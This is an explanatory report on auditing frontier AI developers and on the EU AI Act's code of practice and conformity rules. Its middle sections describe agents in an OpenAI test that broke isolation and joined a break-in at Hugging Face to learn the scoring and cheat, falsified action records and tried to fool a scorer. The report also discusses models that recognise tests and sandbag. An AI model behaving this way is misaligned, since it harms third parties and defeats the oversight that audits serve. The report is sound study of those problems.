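Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for every audit.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors check | What they take on trust | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, using their own tests and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already feasible |
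| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, a sample of the company's own tests, and how it makes decisions | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, training run or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
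| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for levels above AAL-1 depend on investment in better methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. The costs are rough estimates. At the time, AAL-3 looked very difficult at best and AAL-4 looked infeasible. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

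A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, not a safer company. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards are poor, so buyers need to know both the level and the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. They acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and so would benefit if developers bought more assessments.

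### One safety claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says, "We tested our model's safeguards before release, and they block at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks." The figures in this example are invented.

An AAL-1 auditor has three weeks. It sends the model 1,000 requests from its own secret list, and the safeguards fail to block three. With a sample this size, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, which still supports the claim for requests like these. The auditor also reads a summary of the developer's tests and interviews the head of safety. It can report that the safeguards blocked at least 99% of the requests it tried. It can't say whether the developer's own tests took place as described or whether every customer gets the same safeguards.

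An AAL-2 auditor has several months and asks for the logs, which show that the developer ran its test four times with different requests and published only the best result. The auditor also compares the tested model with the versions that customers use, and finds that one sold to large companies has a weaker filter. This filter lets through 60 of the 1,000 requests, so the claim is false for those customers. The release records show that the developer launched the model two days before its safety team signed off.

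The AAL-2 auditor could still miss a version that the developer had hidden. Neither audit shows that the safeguards would stop a determined criminal. If each request independently has a 0.3% chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 requests has about a 60% chance of getting at least one through. Criminals can also split an attack into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts, which a test of single requests would miss.

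### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's risks. The company may have another, riskier model, or may have changed the tested model's settings since the test. A model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once it can use other software. A company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server.

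An audit of only the models on sale would not have examined the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Company-wide audits cost more and expose more secrets than tests of individual models. Auditors have no standard method for combining what they learn about models, computers and management into one judgement. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Testing individual models is still the best way to learn whether a specific safeguard works. An auditor could start with a list of every model the company runs, including internal ones, and use it to decide which to test closely.

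### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in began while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigators' findings and the terms of their access.

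They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, which pushed them to look for other ways to pass. The agents knew the attack was outside their instructions, but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

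It would have been hard to establish the agents' motives without their written reasoning. OpenAI provided about 1,300 unredacted transcripts that included this reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, whereas earlier trials had included only one staff interview.

OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly revised their report after each return visit. On the third visit they received a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search instead of by looking for signs of intrusion. To check whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible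 for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors could use similar checks elsewhere, though in this case OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages.

The investigation still had serious limits:

- It covered only seven questions and, in practice, about one week. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that week.
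- Nobody on the team could run the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- There was too much material to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.
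- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

The METR and Redwood team could say publicly whether OpenAI had made important cuts that the text didn't describe, and it reported none. This right is decent protection against censorship, but it doesn't help with questions that were out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A regulator would probably want to know why OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring had failed, but the team had agreed not to assess the safeguards. OpenAI covered that question in its own report, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. The team did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

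On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. The same commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had extended the investigation twice when the first data were inadequate. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from OpenAI, called the exercise an excellent precedent.

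The investigation doesn't fit neatly into one assurance level. The investigators had less time than an AAL-1 audit usually takes, but they saw raw records and spoke to staff, as AAL-2 auditors would. Their account of what the agents did is much stronger evidence than a company's statement alone, but they did not audit OpenAI's safety controls.

METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations or at least review them.

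### What makes these audits difficult

**Models may recognise a test.** A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. It might also hide an ability that would trigger extra safeguards, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, an auditor would expect two failures instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests would make the auditor more certain of the wrong failure rate, 0.2%.

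The Hugging Face agents thought hard about how they were being tested. They read a published paper about the test and spent days trying to fool a transcript-reading scorer, though OpenAI wasn't using one. They were trying to look more successful than they were, which is different from sandbagging, but both require similar reasoning.

Auditors can make tests resemble ordinary use, keep the questions secret and look for signs in the model's reasoning or internal activity that it has recognized the test. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to train models on the auditors' questions, a promise companies often decline to make. An auditor can plant distinctive text among the questions and later check whether a new model has learned it.

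None of these methods is completely reliable. In at least 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had falsified records of actions. The agents did not seem inclined to falsify their reasoning, but a future model might be. If an auditor can't rule out that a model recognised it was being tested, the auditor should say so and not treat good behaviour in tests as proof of good behaviour elsewhere.

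**Audit findings go out of date.** Developers often update their models, and a new tool or a looser filter can make last month's result misleading. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion list the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and safeguards, and lapse when one of them changes. Auditors could review management once or twice a year, investigate each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to watch for smaller changes. The software can detect changes in a model's pattern of answers, but someone must still decide whether they matter. There is no agreed threshold for that, and one set too low would overwhelm auditors with trivial updates.

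Assessors are scarce partly because few people understand all three of the fields involved, which are AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance. Many of them own shares in a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company it audits, but would let specialists who disclose their shares contribute to part of the work. Large accounting firms could manage the audits and hire AI specialists as subcontractors, and academics could train as part-time auditors.

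AI can do some of the reading, but it isn't cheap. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI processing in six days, which OpenAI paid for. An entire AAL-1 audit might cost that much. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors the AI made. Auditors should at least use models from more than one developer and check a random sample of the results by hand.

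Developers have good reasons to worry about confidentiality, but other industries have ways to protect secrets. When one company considers buying another, a separate team can study sensitive files in a closed room without passing them to colleagues who compete with the seller. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises and computers. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material secret, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

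Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can prepare its model for them. There is less reason to keep an audit's scope and conclusion confidential. An auditor can read the full version of a document and state publicly whether the developer's redactions were reasonable, as METR has done.

### What the auditors hired by 31 December will need

The Joint Commitment requires the six companies' auditors to assess whether internal controls work. An AAL-1 audit isn't enough, because it covers one system and relies mostly on what the company says. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so an auditor hired on 31 December could not reach a well-supported conclusion in January.

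The auditors will also need standards to audit against. Under the timetable Stan reported, the companies' minimum standards for their controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, an auditor could list the company's models, collect records and check compliance with existing policies. It should not help write the new standards, because it would later have to judge its own work. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it audited work it had helped design as a consultant at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

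For an AAL-2 audit, each contract should give the auditor:

- a list of all the company's important models, including those that only its staff use;
- versions of those models without safeguards, and the logs of the company's own tests;
- records of past incidents and release decisions, and interviews with staff of the auditor's choice;
- the right to follow unexpected findings beyond the original scope;
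- permission to publish the assurance level, the scope, the main conclusions and anything the company refused to provide.

Brundage and colleagues think that if a company withholds evidence without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise, a company could do better by hiding a failed control than by disclosing it.

Staffing six audits at once may be harder than funding them. If each audit needed 15 AI specialists, the six would need 90 from a field of a few hundred, many of whom work for governments. An auditor that can't find enough specialists should narrow the audit and say so. A published AAL-1 audit of one named system would be more useful to customers than a company-wide audit that doesn't reveal how much the auditor checked.

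## Complying with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice

The AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the European Union, and these companies can sign a code of practice to show how they meet those duties. General-purpose models can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 covers the same kinds of model, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

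### What a code of practice does in law

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mainly requires every provider of such a model to document it for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

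These duties are vague. Article 55 requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay", but doesn't set a number of days. Under *Article 56*, also reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office organises codes of practice to supply the detail. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers may rely on a code until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and officially referenced. None exists yet for general-purpose models.

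| Document | What it covers | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Legal duties | A presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Legal duties | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
| Code of conduct (Article 95) | Good practice that the Act does not require | No legal benefit under the Act |

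Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider tested a model too lightly. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission would have to presume the tests were adequate unless it found grounds to reject that presumption. The Commission could treat following the code as evidence in the provider's favour, but still decide that the tests fell short of the Act. The code's statement of objectives, on the Future of Life Institute's website, acknowledges that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Brundage and colleagues say that signing and following the code gives developers a presumption of conformity, but Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards.

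The codes of conduct described in *Article 95*, from the same Future of Life Institute collection, are purely voluntary, so a company can ignore one without breaching the Act. Any company or trade association can write one. A code might commit a company to applying some of the rules for high-risk systems to systems that are not high-risk, or to using less energy.

A provider that doesn't sign the code of practice still has to meet its duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about it. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code.

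The Commission could have imposed its own rules if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025. That gave companies a strong reason to help write one, much as the threat of a law did in other industries.

### Who wrote it and who signed

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to lead the drafting, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts and took comments before and after each one. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly had to rely on written comments and large meetings where few could speak. But the experts did not need the providers' agreement, unlike European standards bodies, which work by consensus.

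The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared it adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties took effect.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed this chapter would cover about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

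The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers have not signed either. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would still have the same legal duties and would lose the easier way of showing that they meet them.

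### From a commitment to evidence

The most important safety commitment is to develop, sell or use a model only if the company has found the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text, including the evidence a company must produce. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For example, a developer might assess whether its new model could help criminals attack companies' networks.

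1. **It sets a limit.** The developer's safety framework classes a model as too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can break into half of a set of simulated networks. To leave a safety margin, the developer acts at 35%. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.
2. **It tests the model.** Its testers use a version with as few safeguards as possible and get at least as much out of the model as a capable criminal could. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. The model breaks into 38% of the networks.
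3. **It decides.** Since 38% is above 35%, the developer can't release the model yet. It adds safeguards, attacks them to see whether they hold, and assesses the risk again. This time the model breaks into 4%.
4. **It reports.** By the release date, the AI Office receives a report with all the relevant results, the reasons for considering the risk acceptable and the conditions that would undermine those reasons. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more.
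5. **It keeps the report up to date.** The developer updates the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless an exemption applies. If it learns that the model was involved in a serious cyberattack, it tells the AI Office within five days.

An official could check whether the developer applied the limit in its own framework and whether the samples support its results. Challenging the limit itself would be harder, because the developer chose both the 50% and the 35%. It must justify these figures, but the code sets no common figure. A rival could choose 70% and 60%, release a more dangerous model and still claim to follow the code.

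This commitment also has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it, though each has weakened the promise to pause in its own safety framework. The conflict may matter little in practice, because a company that wants to keep up with a rival can revise what it considers acceptable. But it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, which none of the companies' own frameworks requires.

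Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information.

### The rule on outside evaluators

With two exceptions, the code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power, and must not store or analyse their tests without permission.

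The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "reference model". The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant tests of its abilities, and must not create a materially different risk. A model that was on sale before the code appeared can serve as the reference, even if no outsider evaluated it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception could cover a smaller, cheaper version of an old model, but is unlikely to cover a new frontier model.

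**A company that can't find a qualified evaluator is also exempt.** It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few hundred people work in the field, so a company could struggle to find someone, but it could also cause the problem itself by offering poor terms. The company has to justify using either exception in its report, so the AI Office can look into this.

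An evaluator counts as independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and can reach its own conclusions. The code doesn't specify how much a company can pay an evaluator before the evaluator becomes dependent on it. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one company probably passes and one that earns 80% probably shouldn't, but companies and officials have to decide the cases in between.

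After release, a signatory must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't sue or cut off evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for more detailed guidance on outside evaluation and strong legal protection for evaluators. The code's terms are already better than those METR and Redwood accepted from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

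### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

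Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned safety and others concerned copyright and transparency, especially those sent to companies that had not taken part in voluntary talks or published a summary of their training data. A provider can be fined just for giving a misleading answer.

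The AI Office's first hard cases were the break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

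Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model or ordered one to restrict a model.

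Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, and an internal prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But Article 55 covers risks that come from developing a model, and OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. By signing the code, OpenAI may have promised more than the law requires, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, the code uses the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, so the same dispute could arise over the code.

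The incidents also raise doubts about reporting. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. If he is right, the five-day deadline did not work in the most prominent case so far, because OpenAI either missed it or thought it did not apply. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the code's drafters had recommended, and other channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on the models.

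**The AI Office has few people to check what it receives.** The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 by the autumn. The code's drafters had called for 100. The UK's institute, which has no law to enforce, is much larger. In Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

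In November several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depended on companies' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also asked for the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

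Their criticism is largely fair, because the company writes the report, picks the outside evaluators and declares the risk acceptable. Random samples help, but the company draws them. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, so it could repeat a few of a company's tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

### The earlier code on disinformation

The EU had already tried attaching a voluntary code to a law. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising, among other things, to label political adverts and close fake accounts. The Commission reviewed it in 2020 and found that platforms applied it unevenly, that it lacked common definitions, and that nobody had good measures of whether it worked.

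A stronger version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and regular reports from the largest platforms. Kirsty Park and Stephan Mündges reviewed the first of these reports and found large gaps in what the platforms disclosed. The more detailed commitments made the gaps easier to find but didn't close them. The AI code has the same problem, but outsiders can't read most of the reports made under it.

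Twitter, now X, left the disinformation code in May 2023. That September, a comparison of six platforms in three European countries found that false or misleading posts were easiest to find on Twitter. This doesn't show that leaving the code made Twitter worse, because it may already have been worse than the others, and its new owner had made many other changes.

X's departure showed that a voluntary code can do little to keep a member from leaving, since the Commission could not punish X for it. X was still bound by the Digital Services Act, and the Commission fined it in December 2025 for breaching that law, not the code.

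In July 2025 the disinformation code became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and the yearly audits of large platforms began to cover the commitments each had signed. But platforms could still choose their commitments, and some dropped several before the change, including Google, which withdrew from those on fact-checking. Outsiders have more power to check promises when a code is tied to a law, but companies also have a reason to promise less. Providers of AI models are less able to reduce their obligations this way, because dropping a chapter of the AI code leaves them with the same legal duty and more to explain about how they meet it.

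### Whether the AI code has changed conduct

The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It covers what eight developers had disclosed, or reported in a survey, by November 2025 about outside testing of one leading model each.

| Developer | Signed the safety chapter? | Outside testers | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
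| Anthropic | Yes | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given |
| OpenAI | Yes | Nine named organisations | Between two and three weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Unnamed | Between three and five weeks |
| xAI | Yes | Unnamed | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai | No | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No | None mentioned | Not given |

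All four signatories reported outside testing, compared with one of the four non-signatories. This difference can't be credited to the code. Google's testers worked on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025, xAI released Grok 4 the day before the code appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with outside testers for years. There is a selection effect, because companies that already did most of what the code requires had less to lose by signing.

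Some of the testing also fell short of the code. The longest access OpenAI gave any tester was shorter than the 20 business days suggested in the code, though OpenAI released GPT-5 only days after the duties began. The AI Office had said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith while they put the code into practice. One of OpenAI's nine testers was Microsoft, which would have trouble meeting the code's definition of independence because it is a major investor in OpenAI. Z.ai, which had not signed, let its evaluators publish without its approval once the model was released. Google and Anthropic did not report giving their evaluators the same freedom.

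The institute's wider safety index for summer 2026 has a similar pattern. The four companies that signed the whole code averaged 1.82 out of 4, and the four that signed none of it averaged 0.89. But the three highest-scoring full signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed. The fourth, Mistral, scored lowest of all nine companies and had no published framework. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, or its models may not count as having systemic risk. Meta, which refused to sign, had published a safety framework.

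Just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices align with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). It may have changed its practices or described existing ones in the code's terms. To tell whether a company changed its practices, researchers would need to know what it did before July 2025 and what it does now. The AI Office receives much of this information in companies' reports, and it could help by publishing which outsiders evaluated each model, how long they had and whether the company used an exception.

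There is no good evidence yet that the code has made models safer or changed a decision to release one. The code has probably changed what companies write down and send to a regulator, because they previously had no duty to send the EU anything comparable.

### Diluted, or made workable

Critics who think industry weakened the code can point to the rule on outside evaluators. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, signatories to the first draft would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final version lets companies skip outside evaluation if they can't find an evaluator, and doesn't name the AI Office as a tester. Providers also had better access to the drafters than anyone else. The safety chapter uses the word "appropriate" throughout, often where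 a number or a minimum would have been easier to enforce.

But industry did not get everything it wanted. During the drafting, lobbyists objected to six-monthly reports and to giving outside evaluators so much time, computing power and access. The final code kept both requirements, with exceptions. The second exception for evaluators was hard to avoid, because a strict rule would have kept models off the market whenever a few small evaluators were busy. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that at least one large developer found the code too demanding, though Meta may simply have wanted to resist regulation.

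The strongest argument that the code made vague duties workable is that it set specific deadlines. It replaced "without undue delay" with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A company can plan for those deadlines, and an official can tell whether it missed one. The drafters called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Although they were judging their own work, neither White House pledge contains anything as specific.

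Other parts still need interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on just one commitment, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarifying. The signatories also have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. This is a reasonable way to develop rules for a technology that changes every few months, provided that someone other than the signatories decides what "appropriate" means.

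On balance, the lack of checks on what companies report is a bigger problem than the wording of the code. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so by mid-2027 it could set common limits for the worst risks and narrow the exception for companies that can't find an evaluator. It can test a model itself without waiting for that review.

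## Self-assessment, notified bodies and certificates for high-risk AI

Providers of general-purpose models follow a code of practice because they have no harmonised standard yet. For systems classed as high-risk, the AI Act uses an older method from EU product safety law, the one used for the CE mark on toys and lifts. The provider must show before sale that the system meets the legal requirements. Most providers can assess this themselves, but in some cases an independent organisation called a notified body has to agree.

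### What counts as high-risk

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed many of these rules, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text. AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment for health or safety reasons. AI is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of both kinds, robot-assisted surgery for products and CV-sorting software for the list.

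A provider can claim that a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but software that ranks applicants almost certainly would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these distinctions by February 2026, but Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) still described them as a draft in June.

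A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasons and enter a short summary of them in an EU database. This gives outsiders a list of claims to challenge, though a provider could still break the law by not registering. In New York, an employer that decides the bias audit law doesn't apply to it doesn't have to tell anyone.

The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay allows time for the necessary standards and support measures. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to when this support became available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The final law has fixed dates,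 so the duties will begin even if the standards are late.

Systems already on sale when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without ever assessing it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

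### Which systems need a notified body

| System | If the provider fully applies harmonised standards | If it doesn't, or there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems on the list | The provider chooses self-assessment or a notified body | Notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The procedure in the law on that product | The procedure in the law on that product |

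The Act calls self-assessment "internal control" and sets out its three steps in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the AI system's technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirms that its development of the system and its plans for monitoring it match the documentation.

### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It must use internal control, and no notified body is involved. Before selling the tool, it has to:

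1. set up a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and reporting incidents;
2. identify the risks to applicants and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable;
3. test the tool against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand;
4. write technical documentation covering the design, the training data, the test results and any potentially discriminatory effects;
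5. sign a declaration of conformity, add a CE mark and register the tool in the EU database.

The company decides what counts as acceptable. It might require the tool to select women at no less than 75% of the rate for men. A tool that scored 78% would then pass, although it would fall below the 80% threshold of the American four-fifths rule. A national authority can demand the documentation for ten years after the tool goes on sale and may disagree with the company's threshold, but nobody outside the company has to approve that threshold in advance.

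Outsiders can see less in the EU than in New York, where employers must publish results for each group. The EU database will contain the declaration and the instructions for use, which must state how accurate the tool is, but not the technical documentation. However, the EU requires the maker to reduce the risks it finds, while a New York employer can keep using a tool after publishing terrible results.

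The main argument for self-assessment is that thousands of companies may sell listed systems, while few people are qualified to assess them. An outside assessor chosen by the provider might also be lenient, for the same reasons as other auditors, so the public may lose less from self-assessment than it seems. But if nobody checks a self-assessment, the CE mark is little more than the provider's promise that the system complies. National authorities could test a random sample of self-assessed tools, as back-checkers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If many failed, the Commission would have good grounds to use its power to require notified bodies for more of the listed uses. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

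### A face-recognition system

Suppose another company sells cameras that identify people in a crowd by comparing their faces with a database, and that national law allows this use. If the duties applied today, the company would need a notified body, because the harmonised standards it would have to follow to assess itself are not ready. Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan to unlock a phone, is not on the list.

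The company can choose any notified body, but must declare that it hasn't also applied to another. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. If satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years, and then audits the company periodically. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does this work instead.

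Notified bodies may not sell consultancy to anyone who makes high-risk AI systems. They must also tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a company to hide its rejection from a more lenient assessor.

Finishing the standards will reduce outside checking of biometric systems, because companies that apply them in full can switch to self-assessment. A legislator who copies this arrangement should be confident that the standards are good enough to replace an outside assessor.

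### Who writes the standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. According to the European Commission, its members come from industry, academia and civil society, and experts join through their national standards bodies.

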